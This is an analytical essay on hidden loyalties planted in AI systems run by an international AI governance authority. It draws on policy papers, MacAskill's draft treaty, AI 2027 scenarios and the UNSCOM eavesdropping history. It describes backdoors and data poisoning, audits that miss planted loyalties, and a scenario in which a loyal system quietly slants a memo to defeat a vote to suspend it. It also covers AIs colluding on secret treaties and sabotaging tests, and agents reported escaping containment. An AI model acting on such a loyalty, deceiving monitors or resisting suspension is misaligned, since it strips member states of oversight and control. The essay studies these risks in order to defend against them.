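# Hidden loyalties in the AI systems of an international authority

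## What a hidden loyalty is and how an authority could acquire one

An international authority for advanced AI would be a body that states create by treaty to jointly govern the most capable AI systems. Depending on its mandate, it might inspect data centres, cap or license large training runs, test models before their release, or own a model outright. It would have far more records than its staff could read, so it would use AI systems in its own work, and it would probably get those systems from outsiders. A company would have trained the model, one state would host the servers, and a contractor would send the updates. All of these parties would care how the authority decides, and any of them might cause the system to favour that party and hide that it was doing so.

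No such authority exists. By late November 2026 the United Nations had a scientific panel on AI and had scheduled an informal General Assembly session for 15 December and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* It is still unclear who could enforce any rules that came out of these meetings. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to set up a framework for AI risks by next year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

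The United States and China hold separate talks. In September they agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, telling reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". After the two presidents met again in November, the US Treasury Secretary spoke of an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, the closest thing to a new institution. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World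 AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists its aims as cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", and mentions no power to inspect or license anything.

International organisations faced the problem of divided loyalty in their human staff long before AI. Under Article 100 of the UN Charter of 1945, UN officials may not seek or accept instructions from any government or other outside authority, and member states promise to respect this and not to try to influence them. The rule for officials works, when it does, because an official knows about it, notices when an ambassador pressures him, can report it, and can lose his job. Nobody can hold software to a rule in that way. The rule for states would carry over more easily, since states could promise not to interfere with the authority's AI systems. Each member would then want a way to check that the others had kept the promise.

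### Principals, triggers and backdoors

A principal is the person, company, state or body whose interests or instructions an AI system or a member of staff serves. Under Article 100, the UN is meant to be the only principal of its staff. An AI system has a hidden loyalty if somebody deliberately made it tend to serve a particular principal and did not disclose this. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) calls this a secret loyalty, and lists a hostile state, an executive at an AI company and other powerful actors as possible principals. "Loyalty" is a metaphor. It means that the system's outputs and actions favour one party because somebody made them do so, whether or not the system has anything like feelings.

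Such a tendency can go unseen because engineers can't read an AI model line by line, as they can an ordinary program. A model consists of weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs fit the examples, and no single weight means "favour State A".

Older research on planted behaviour concerns backdoors. A backdoor is a planted behaviour, usually one fixed action, that appears in response to a particular input or situation, called the trigger, such as a code phrase, a date or the name of a company. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (Kwon, 2026) distinguishes the two by who makes the decisions. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses both the trigger and the action during training. With a full loyalty, the attacker supplies only a general aim, to advance somebody's interests. This demands much more of the model, which must work out each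 time what the principal wants, whether the situation offers an opportunity, whether acting would be too risky, and which action would help.

Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues describe the range between these two by how widely the loyalty activates, from a single trigger to every task the system performs, and by how freely the model chooses what to do. A hypothetical monitoring body works under a treaty that caps the computing power any developer may use to train a model. Its AI system reads power and network records from data centres, ranks sites for inspection and drafts findings for the council of member states. State A has planted a loyalty in the system.

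| | One fixed action | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Active only in a rare situation** | When a record carries the registration number of one particular data centre, the system marks the record as complete. | The system works faithfully until the council schedules a vote on suspending the authority. Then it does whatever helps State A: it plays up doubts in the evidence, drafts a weak legal memo, or delivers a translation late. |
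| **Active all the time** | Every week the system ranks State A's sites a few places lower on the inspection list than their records justify. | In every task the system looks for something useful to State A, such as a question to leave out of an inspection plan, or advice on which company should build its successor. |

Some of these would be harder to catch than others. An inspector who ranked the sites by hand for a year and compared the lists would probably notice the weekly tilt. The false "complete" would be easy to prove once somebody tried the right registration number, but almost impossible to find by chance. The loyalty that waits for the vote seems the worst of the four for member states. The vote may happen only once in the authority's lifetime, so there is no past behaviour to study, and a rehearsal may not resemble the real vote closely enough to trigger the loyalty.

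In published experiments, researchers have built only loyalties near the narrow end of this range. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, judged that models still lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for somebody in the way the bottom right cell describes, though they thought this might change soon. Their judgement may soon be out of date. In July 2026, according to Biometric Update, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody has suggested that the agents were serving a hidden principal, but they were able to act without authorisation for a long time.

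### What a hidden loyalty is not

AI systems usually have open loyalties. Developers publish documents, often called model specs, that set out how a model should behave and whose instructions come first. An authority could sign a contract under which its system obeys the host state's courts, and a government that disliked the clause could refuse to join. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties. They want technical work on secret loyalties because these are designed to escape all three. In a body with many members, however, some may know about a term that others do not. If only the supplier and the host state know about it, it has to count as hidden.

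A model can be biased without anyone intending it. One that learned mostly from English-language sources might read one government's explanations more charitably than another's, and the disfavoured country may suffer just as much as if the bias were deliberate. Banerjee and Aarne rank a deliberately planted political slant as the mildest form of what they call subversion, below backdoors and loyalties, because standard tests find it fairly easily. Finding a slant does not show whether someone planted it. When users discovered in 2025 that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions, xAI called the behaviour unintended.

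Training can also leave a model with a goal that nobody chose. AI safety researchers call this misalignment and have worried about it for much longer than hidden loyalties. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* distinguishes where a goal came from and whether it is a loyalty. (A schemer is a model that conceals its goals from its overseers.) An extremist could plant an ideology without making the model loyal to any person or group, and a badly designed reward could accidentally make a model loyal to its maker's chief executive.

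Whether a loyalty was planted or arose by accident matters to defenders. Someone who plants a loyalty has to interfere with training from outside, which tends to leave traces in logs and data, and risks a career or a reputation. But a planter can also study the audit and prepare the model to pass it, whereas an accidental loyalty does not adapt to tests. The essay also points out that accidental loyalties, if common, would provide cover for deliberate ones. An accused government could reply that the model simply came out that way, and its accusers would need evidence that someone planted the loyalty as well as evidence that it exists.

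A supplier's ability to turn a system off is a different risk from a hidden loyalty. In June 2026, according to Biometric Update, a US government directive required the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both for everyone for 18 days. An authority that relied on either model would have noticed the loss at once. Security engineers treat this as a failure of availability, meaning that a system is not there when its users need it, while a hidden loyalty is a failure of integrity, meaning that somebody has secretly altered what the system does. An outage on the day of a vote could help a government as much as a slanted report, but everybody would ask who had caused it.

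### Who could plant one, and where

The developer has the easiest access to an AI system. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* names company leaders and state actors as the leading suspects. Senior executives and technical leads can reach the training systems directly, can get around monitoring, and will be among the last people automation replaces. A rogue employee has less of this access and may be working for himself or for a foreign intelligence service, so the person who plants a loyalty may not be the one it serves. The essay predicts that several states will have covert insiders at the leading companies by the time AI systems can do AI research on their own.

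An authority would add to that list. The host state has legal power over companies and staff on its territory, and its officials can enter the authority's building. A member government can second engineers, pay for a component or donate equipment, all of which look like ordinary support for the authority. Members also have a motive that most software suppliers lack, because the authority's findings would be about them.

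The number of suspects is at least manageable. The same essay counts roughly 25 high-priority principals worldwide for a leading company's model, or 500 to 2,000 if one includes every insider with access to the training systems, and auditors could test for loyalty to each by name. An authority's list would start with its own members and suppliers. Kwon accepts the point but warns that, while testing a suspected backdoor takes one run with the right input, testing for loyalty to a given government takes many scenarios, followed by an argument about whether the favouritism is systematic or noise.

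The earliest point at which a loyalty could enter is the training data. Banerjee and Aarne regard this as the main route, partly because the attacker needs no one inside the company. Their example is a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and allowed users to get past its safety rules. Kwon cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. He expects a loyalty that carries over to new situations to take more documents, though nobody has measured how many. More than one company trains its models on public data, so an attack on that data could affect several suppliers.

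Anyone who can alter the finished model's weights can also alter the system, including the developer's staff, intruders and whoever runs the servers. Standing instructions, the text that an operator places in front of every task, are the easiest part to change. They are also the easiest to read, but the authority may not be able to see them if the supplier runs the system on its own machines. Developers keep training their models after release, so the system that inspectors approved in March may not be the one in use in June. Later training may also remove a planted loyalty, which gives an advantage to whichever party handles the system last.

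An authority could confirm that every weight matched the approved copy and still depend on chips that it did not make and could not easily inspect. Finally, a monitoring system, often another AI model, watches the first model for misconduct. Kwon notes that monitoring helps only if the monitor itself is trustworthy. If an authority bought both systems from one supplier, the monitor would not be an independent check on that supplier.

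### How seriously to take the threat

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar made the best-known case for worrying in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which is about national governments. They argue that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance limits what he can do. AI systems that replaced these people and answered to one person would remove that limit. If the public would not accept openly loyal systems, someone could build systems whose loyalty stays hidden during testing and takes effect only after deployment.

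They give two reasons why the tests might fail. A company well ahead of its rivals may have stronger AI than its auditors, and the auditors may not get the access to a model's internals or training data that the best detection methods need. They add that loyal systems could pass on their loyalty when they help build their successors, in which case inspecting only the delivered product would be too late.

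A hidden loyalty could seriously harm an authority by doing far less than staging a coup. Keeping one site off the inspection list for two years might be enough to defeat the treaty. An attacker would therefore need a competent model in the right place, not a superhuman one. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* sets three conditions for catastrophic harm: the attacker can train the intended loyalty into the model, the model can conceal it, and the model is capable enough and well enough placed to act on it. The author thinks the first condition is met or nearly so and is least sure about the second. A monitoring body that runs on AI would, by design, give its models the placement that the third condition requires.

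Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar conceded in April 2025 that it would then have been very difficult to put a loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing, because models could deceive only crudely and the training took a lot of skilled work by people who might talk. Some of this is now out of date. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues report that researchers can already train openly available models to have loyalties that black-box audits miss. In these audits, the auditor may only send inputs and read outputs.

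The sceptics still have a strong point, because as of late November 2026 nobody has publicly identified a deliberately planted loyalty in a deployed frontier model. The two nearest cases are Grok's deference to Musk, which nobody has shown was deliberate, and a behaviour that was deliberately planted in DeepSeek R1 but served any user who knew about it.

How much we can conclude from the lack of reported cases depends on how good the searches have been. If audits miss loyalties that researchers planted, they could miss others. The lack of reports is some evidence that large companies don't routinely plant hidden loyalties, because doing so would involve many people, and some of them would probably have talked by now. It is much weaker evidence that no state has done so through one well-placed insider.

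A more hopeful argument is that planted loyalties should be easier to fight than accidental misalignment. The attacker has to get a model to hold exactly the intended goal and no other, which is hard and can fail. Defenders can study how such attacks work by running them. Catching one attempt can also stop the attacker from trying again, because a company can dismiss an engineer and a prosecutor can charge him. This last advantage would be weakest in an international authority. If the attacker were a member government, the authority would have to accuse one of its own owners, possibly the one that hosts its servers, and that government would keep its seat and vote while the other members argued about the evidence.

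## A draft treaty for a jointly owned AI project

If an authority can't trust any single supplier, its members might try to own the system together. The philosopher William MacAskill sets out such an arrangement in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) and attaches a draft treaty in plain English. The project would build AGI, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that set up a global network of communications satellites.

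MacAskill describes the specifics of his draft treaty as almost certainly off-base, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents the plan as work in progress from a line of research that the organisation doesn't currently plan to continue. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he adds that he has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Finding a gap in the draft is therefore not much of a criticism of him. But the draft is concrete enough to test against a particular attack, and one of its clauses is about loyalty.

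### Owners, builders and hosts

The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the semiconductor supply chain depends on. Other countries could join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the project's approval. Countries outside the project that accepted the same limit would be "in good standing" and receive some equity and access to its models, while the rest would lose all AI-related trade.

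The project would own the models but contract out their development to one or more companies. MacAskill's examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of them American or owned by an American parent. Half of the computing power would be on US territory and half in other founding countries. The US government, which would have the most votes, would therefore also have legal power over the likely developer and the largest host site, and could put pressure on the contractor without going through the treaty.

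Intelsat began in much the same way. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had established, managed it for its first 15 years, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. Forethought treats Intelsat as evidence that other countries will accept a lopsided arrangement if it brings them benefits they couldn't get alone. MacAskill's plan relies on the same bargain, in which other countries get real influence over a few decisions and the US gets to "call the shots day to day", in the words of Forethought's overview.

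### The voting arithmetic

Votes are based on equity. The United States receives 52% of the equity, and the eight other founders share 15%. Another 10% goes to countries in good standing, half of it in equal portions and half by population. Newcomers can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies and individuals may also buy equity, but only countries can vote.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can pass them alone, and the others, who hold at most 48%, can't pass one against its opposition. Major decisions need two thirds. The United States can block these but is 14.7 points short of passing them alone. The other founders hold 15 points between them, so all nine founders together have 67%, a third of a point more than they need.

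That holds if other countries buy the whole 23%. But MacAskill also invites companies worth more than a trillion dollars to buy in, and each share a company buys removes a vote from the count.

| Who holds the 23% that is for sale | United States | All nine founders | Everyone except the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries hold all of it | 52.0% of votes | 67.0% | 48.0% |
| Countries hold half, companies half | 58.8% | 75.7% | 41.2% |
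| Companies hold all of it | 67.5% | 87.0% | 32.5% |

The United States reaches two thirds of the votes once companies hold 22 of the 23 points. If unsold shares carry no votes, it would also start with 67.5% and keep its two thirds until other countries had bought more than one point. These figures assume that the 10% reserve for countries in good standing carries votes. But the draft treaty treats influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so a country that is merely in good standing may have no vote. Companies would then need to buy only 12 points for the United States to reach two thirds.

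How much this matters depends on the rule for major decisions, and MacAskill gives two versions. In the main text, a major decision needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, which means six of the nine. The draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes. Under the main text's rule, the United States always has to persuade five other founders. Under the draft treaty's rule, it might not have to persuade anyone. It could also reach 67% with one rich newcomer that had bought 15 points, even if every other founder objected. MacAskill doesn't explain the difference, which may just be a slip in summarising. Smaller founders would have good reason to insist on the main text's rule.

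The draft counts as major the choice of lab, the constraints on the model's specification, the timing of deployment, the release of weights, enforcement and amendments to the treaty. Choosing the lab therefore needs a two-thirds majority. The list omits the choice of who tests the lab's work and routine updates to a model already in use, either of which an attacker could use to plant a loyalty. Unless negotiators added them, the United States could decide both alone. That would help the United States if it were the attacker, but also any other attacker, who would have only one government's procedures to get past.

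### Safeguards against seizure

MacAskill is most concerned that the United States might take over the data centres once they have produced AGI. He proposes kill switches in the data centres, which the leaders of all founding members could use. He also wants the project to encrypt the model's weights and hand out the decryption key in parts, so that nobody can decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agree.

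He suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard cryptographic method, for the second of these. It hides the key as the value at zero of a random polynomial. For a threshold of six, the polynomial has degree five, and each founder, from the United States to New Zealand, would get one point on its curve. Any six points determine the curve and so reveal the key, while five points leave every possible key equally likely.

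Both devices appear only in the main text, not in the draft treaty. MacAskill admits in a footnote that the United States might not accept shared switches. In a milder variant, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy its share if it thought the others were breaking the agreement.

These measures would help against a seizure. If a government sent troops into a data centre, its partners could switch off the machines, and the government could not open a stored copy of the model. The protection is weaker while the model is running, because it has to be decrypted to run.

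A hidden loyalty does not require anyone to seize anything. Encryption preserves a file exactly, so six founders who combined their points to decrypt the model would also get back whatever its maker had put into it. The encryption could even hinder an inspection, because an auditor would need six founders to agree before examining the stored weights. A founder with something to hide could therefore block the examination with three allies. Spreading the data centres over several countries makes it harder for one host to tamper with every site, but all the sites would run copies of the same model, including any hidden loyalty it had.

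The kill switches have a different weakness. Turning off the system would halt the project's work in every member country, so no leader would do it on suspicion alone. Most of the evidence that might confirm the suspicion would come from records and reports that the system had helped to produce. MacAskill also leaves open whether one leader could turn it off without the others.

### The clause about loyalty

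In the draft treaty, MacAskill includes the constraints on the model's specification, or spec, among the major decisions. For example, he writes that they should rule out loyalty to one country or one person. Read literally, the clause doesn't rule out loyalty to a company, which is an odd omission because a company would build the system. It also doesn't rule out loyalty to a group of three governments. Negotiators could fix both omissions with a few words.

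The larger difficulty is that the clause governs only the written specification. If the attacker is the contractor, or someone inside it, the specification will be impeccable but the weights will not match it. Verifying a match is hard even when nobody is attacking. In *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, the leading company trains its model to adopt written goals and principles but can't check whether the training worked. The most it can claim is that the model seems to follow the document so far.

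The treaty's testing requirements could miss a hidden loyalty. The draft defines a "safe" model as one that the project has tested extensively to minimise the risk of losing control of it, and that can't help rogue actors with catastrophic plans such as new bioweapons. A "secure" model is one that nobody can steal or realistically alter into an unsafe one. A model that quietly ranked one member's sites lower for inspection could meet both definitions, because it would be under control, though the wrong party would control it. The ban on alteration would not apply, since it covers only changes that make the model unsafe as the draft defines it. A slanted model would presumably fail the third requirement, that AGI should be "beneficial" and improve the decisions of groups, but the draft attaches no test to that.

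The obvious fix is to add hidden loyalties to the list of things the project must test for, and to make the choice of testers a major decision. How much this would help depends on how good the audits are, and researchers have already trained models with hidden loyalties that black-box audits miss.

A treaty could also borrow a measure from *AI 2027*. In one of its two endings, an oversight committee of executives and officials runs the leading AI project. Every committee member can read the logs of everyone's interactions with the most capable models, so that no member can secretly get the AI's help against the others. In an authority, shared logs would make it much riskier for a member to send the system private orders after delivery, but they would do less against a loyalty that needs no further orders.

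### A vote to suspend the system

Suppose the project has run for several years. Its AI system schedules training runs, monitors members' data centres for forbidden training and drafts papers for the board. The system is secretly loyal to State A, a founder with 2% of the votes, but acts on that loyalty only once there is a motion to suspend it. Until then it treats all members alike, so its years of good service don't reveal the loyalty.

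A dispute over computing time then escalates, and several members propose suspending the system for three months while outsiders examine it. Nobody suspects State A. The dispute is unrelated to the system's hidden loyalty, but it has created the situation that triggers it.

Assume that countries have bought all the shares for sale and that the motion counts as a major decision. The United States supports it with 52% of the votes, five other founders add 10%, and three newcomers add 5.5%. With 67.5% of the votes and six founders, the motion would pass under either version of the rule. But one of those newcomers, which holds 2%, is undecided and asks the system to assess the risks. The system's assessment estimates that monitoring would be down for five months rather than three. It opens with the danger that an outside country would use the gap to train a forbidden model, and mentions further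 down that human inspectors could cover most of the work. Every statement in it is defensible. The newcomer abstains, support drops to 65.5%, and the motion fails.

Afterwards, investigators have very little to examine, because a cautious official could have written the same paper and one paper isn't enough to show a pattern. The attacker only needed the system to be somewhat persuasive to one reader on one occasion.

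The founders who lost would still have their kill switches, but to use them they would have to override the treaty's procedure and shut down monitoring for everybody, based on a suspicion that the board had just declined to act on. If the switches depended on a network that the system managed, they might fail, so a founder would want a switch that a person could throw by hand.

A system loyal to the United States wouldn't need to persuade anyone, because the other members' 48% of the vote can't pass any motion, major or ordinary. Four of them could prevent a new decryption by refusing to combine their points on the curve, but copies already running would continue to run. The other members could stop those copies only by using the switches. The system could then help the United States mainly by reassuring the other founders, or by warning Washington that they were about to act.

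Members can remove an authority only if they can learn that something is wrong, agree on it and then carry out the decision. In this example, the suspect system is involved in all three steps. A hidden loyalty that activates only during an attempt to remove the authority can leave every other function intact, so members will believe they can remove it until they try. States might accept an unequal treaty because they expect to be able to leave or renegotiate it, so this matters well beyond a single vote.

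MacAskill makes his draft treaty an interim arrangement because he wants to avoid locking in major decisions. It requires the parties to renegotiate and agree on definitive terms within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. This is sensible, but it means an attacker would know years in advance when a hidden loyalty would be most valuable.

Members could take some precautions even if they could not detect a loyalty. They could keep the system out of any decision about itself by having human staff prepare the papers, count the votes and operate the switches. Every national delegation would have to do the same, since many would probably be using the project's models at home. Members could also reverse the default, so that the system's authorisation lapsed each year unless two thirds of the votes renewed it. The United States could not then keep the system running with 52% of the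 votes, and a loyal system would have to win a supermajority every year instead of taking two percentage points from a single motion. The annual votes would also give auditors a series of similar occasions to compare. However, members with slightly more than a third of the votes could threaten to let monitoring lapse whenever they wanted a concession.

### Building the treaty into the AI

MacAskill's design has one shared system that should be loyal to no state. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, proposes that each state keep its own agents, which would follow that state's instructions loyally but refuse any action that violated a designated treaty. Their loyalty would be open, and the treaty would limit it. The hope is that states could make commitments that don't depend on continued good will, because the agents carrying out a government's policy would refuse to breach the treaty.

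The article describes the mechanism as "verifiable and self-executing" if it proves technically and legally feasible. Verification is one of the difficulties it starts from. Inspectors checking that every party instructs its AI systems lawfully would need intrusive access that might expose military or commercial secrets, which the article calls a security-transparency tradeoff. Treaty-following agents would reduce the need to watch what each government orders, but the other parties would still need to know that the agents always refuse orders that violate the treaty and that nobody has trained in an exception. In one of the article's examples, the company Scale AI marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on data that included the norms of international humanitarian law. A treaty partner would learn something from this about the model's training data, but very little about what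 the model would refuse to do.

Treaty-following would also do little about the suspension vote. A slanted memo doesn't breach a treaty unless the treaty forbids it, so the drafters would need a rule for AI systems like the one Article 100 of the UN Charter sets for officials. Somebody would then have to interpret that rule. The article discusses having the agents apply the usual law of treaty interpretation, or creating special bodies to settle disputes. An agent loyal to one state could read an ambiguous clause in that state's favour, and the article lists the exploitation of loopholes among the obstacles to AI treaties.

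In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, a single AI enforces the treaty. American and Chinese systems, each secretly pursuing its own goals, persuade their governments to replace both with a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1. Its stated purpose is to help both nations flourish. The two countries swap out their chips under genuine international monitoring, but Consensus-1 serves the two AIs that designed it rather than any state.

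The other ending is closer to the problem of an international authority. In it, the American system works for its owners, while the Chinese system would betray its own country. The two systems agree on a decoy treaty for the public and a real one that gives the American side most of the resources in space and almost complete freedom to act on Earth. Beijing doesn't know about the real treaty, though the White House does. Consensus-1, which was jointly designed, enforces both treaties and so secretly favours one of the two governments.

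An earlier exchange in that ending shows why neither side could settle the matter by testing. American diplomats tell the Chinese that their model is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then supply tests for the Chinese to run on their own machines. The model passes, but the Americans suggest that it sabotaged the tests. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, American officials order two rival models to test each other, and human scientists find the results ambiguous. There too, Consensus-1 enforces both a public arms control treaty and a secret deal between AIs.

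These stories assume AI far beyond anything that exists, and they are not evidence that a treaty would go this way. They are useful for examining an argument that Kokotajlo and colleagues make in a commentary beside the story. They argue that once developers know how to align a superintelligence to a specification, they can align it to a treaty, and the remaining difficulty is monitoring that both sides really make the replacement. This seems right about what a developer could build. But the same skill would also let a developer add a secret clause, and counting the replaced chips would not reveal it. In the second ending, enforcing the treaty takes precedence over any later order or attempt at retraining, and the new chips can run nothing else. This stops either government from backing out of the public treaty, but it would also stop anyone from removing a secret clause.

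## American listening equipment inside the UN inspections of Iraq

The secret treaty clauses in those scenarios are fictional. But according to a detailed press account, a monitoring system that a UN body ran in Iraq in the 1990s also secretly served one of the UN's member states.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. It created the United Nations Special Commission, or UNSCOM, to make sure that Iraq did so, while the International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with nuclear weapons. In a report to the council, a UN review panel credited UNSCOM with accounting for 817 of the 819 banned missiles that Iraq had imported and with supervising or certifying the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions (Amorim, 1999, *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman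 of the Panels*). But UNSCOM relied mainly on staff whom national governments lent to it and continued to pay, as the United Nations (2000) later noted in the plan for UNSCOM's successor.

UNSCOM also had to make sure that Iraq did not restart its weapons programs, so from May 1993 it installed video cameras, eventually more than 300, at weapons plants and research sites. Gellman (1999), a Washington Post reporter, gives the most detailed account of this system. At first the cameras recorded onto magnetic tape, which inspectors based in Baghdad periodically drove out to collect. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, through relay stations that boosted the signal. Inspectors could now watch a distant factory almost live. The United States lent UNSCOM technicians to install and maintain the new equipment.

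### The interception that UNSCOM requested

In the same years, UNSCOM was listening to Iraqi radio traffic on its own initiative. People often confuse this operation with the one Gellman reported in March 1999, and the US government's defence of its conduct mostly concerns UNSCOM's own operation. Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reposts a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999 that describes that operation step by step.

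Inspectors had concluded that Iraq was hiding weapons. In 1995 Scott Ritter, a former US Marine who worked for UNSCOM, proposed that Israeli intelligence lend the inspectors commercial radio scanners. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired the commission, approved the plan in 1996. Inspectors carried the scanners into Iraq and recorded the coded traffic of the units that hid the weapons. The inspectors couldn't decode the recordings, so they passed them to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. The units also guarded Saddam Hussein, which made the recordings valuable to any government that wanted to overthrow him.

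Gellman reported in the Post in January 1999 that Ekeus had complained to the director of the CIA in a September 1996 memo that UNSCOM had carried out three of these missions and received none of the data. In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and replaced the scanners with automated receivers that sent the traffic by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. The NSA sent back partial transcripts, whereas Israel had supplied complete ones. Only Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekeus, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, could see them.

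US officials said they passed on everything relevant to the inspections, but UNSCOM had no way to check. At one point UNSCOM officials were suspicious enough that the Americans arranged for them to visit NSA headquarters and look at the raw material. The Clinton administration confirmed and defended the listening operation in January 1999. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, officials argued that UN resolutions asked for such help, and that it was Iraq's fault if the same institutions guarded both the weapons and the regime.

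### The antennas in the relay stations

The second operation, as Gellman described it on 2 March 1999, used the camera system. Iraqi commanders communicated with their forces over microwave links, which send a narrow beam from one hilltop to the next and are hard to pick up from aircraft or satellites. UNSCOM's relay stations gave the United States a reason to put radio equipment on the ground nearby. The technicians on loan were intelligence operatives. They fitted the stations with antennas that could intercept the microwave traffic and placed some stations close to important points in the Iraqi military network. The system's main designer worked for US military intelligence, and at least two other technicians belonged to the CIA's clandestine service.

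| | The interception UNSCOM requested | The eavesdropping reported in March 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Coded radio traffic of the units that hid weapons and guarded Saddam Hussein | Microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their forces |
| **Equipment** | Portable scanners, later automated American receivers | Antennas hidden in the relay stations for the cameras |
| **Who at UNSCOM knew** | The chairmen, Duelfer and some inspectors | Duelfer, according to unnamed sources |
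| **Value to the inspectors** | Helped them understand how Iraq hid weapons | None |
| **US government's position** | Confirmed and defended it | Neither confirmed nor denied it |

An unnamed US official told Gellman that the agencies acted in secret because they wanted independent access to Iraqi communications and did not want to rely on a multinational body that might change how it worked. Others told him that the government had considered the danger of discrediting international arms control but went ahead because the stakes in Iraq were high and discovery seemed unlikely.

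All of this rests on US government employees who would not give their names and on documents about a classified operation. The government's public position shifted without ever becoming an admission. In January a senior official had told reporters that everyone whom the United States put on UNSCOM worked for UNSCOM. A week before Gellman's article, a State Department spokesman called charges of espionage inside the commission "unfathomable" except as help for Iraqi propaganda. Once Gellman presented his findings, spokesmen for four parts of the government declined to repeat any categorical denial. David Leavy, a White House spokesman, told reporters that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, and refused to comment on whether UNSCOM had been kept in the dark, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

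Ekeus didn't believe the story. He told Gellman that the relay stations stood in the open and that Iraqi counterintelligence agents, who took them apart all the time, would have noticed a part that had nothing to do with video. This is a serious objection, because Iraq had for years accused UNSCOM of spying and would surely have put a hidden antenna on display. But a relay station is full of antennas and radio circuits, so one more would be hard to recognise as foreign without the design drawings. The account seems likely to be right in outline, mainly because the government stopped denying it, but nobody has published physical evidence that would settle the matter.

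### Why UNSCOM missed it

The commission depended on the people who were deceiving it to explain what their equipment did. The designer and his team made repeated "maintenance" trips to Iraq between September 1995 and June 1996 and disclosed very little about them. Their secrecy led to repeated clashes between the designer and James Moore, UNSCOM's director of operations, but Moore was a US Air Force colonel, and Washington eventually recalled him. According to Gellman's sources in Washington, the CIA had also told Duelfer about the operation so that he could help keep headquarters staff from interfering. Duelfer didn't return Gellman's calls.

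The equipment also sent pictures to Baghdad as UNSCOM wanted, so an inspector who tested it would have found it working. The antennas, the power supply and the visits by American engineers all had an innocent explanation, because a video link needs them too.

UNSCOM's technical staff detected short bursts of radio signals from the ground that coincided with flights by American U-2 spy planes, but couldn't identify the source. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and suggested to Tehran that Americans were running an eavesdropping operation out of the UN's offices. Britain intercepted his message, and in May 1997 its signals intelligence agency asked the NSA for an explanation but did not get one. Iran and Britain therefore had grounds for suspicion almost two years before the public did. Nothing in Gellman's account suggests that either warned the UN.

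What we know came from insiders who talked to journalists. In January 1999 advisers to Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, told the Post that he had convincing evidence about the requested interception. One of them said Annan would rather see the press report it than confront the UN's most important member. A day later, Annan's spokesman said that he had "no evidence of any kind" that UNSCOM had assisted US intelligence (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). Washington insiders then gave journalists the story of the hidden antennas. By then the inspectors had left Iraq and the Americans had abandoned the eavesdropping.

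Annan's caution suggests another reason nobody has reported a hidden loyalty in a deployed AI system. An organisation that finds one may decide that disclosing it would be too damaging.

### New rules for the successor

The inspections had already stopped before the press reports appeared. Iraq had banned them in August 1998, and UNSCOM's staff had left before American and British air strikes that December. The reports made it harder to restart inspections under the same name. Arms Control Today wrote that the January reports might have fatally undermined the commission's credibility, and Butler announced in February that he would not seek another term. Gellman wrote that the deceptions "eventually helped destroy" UNSCOM.

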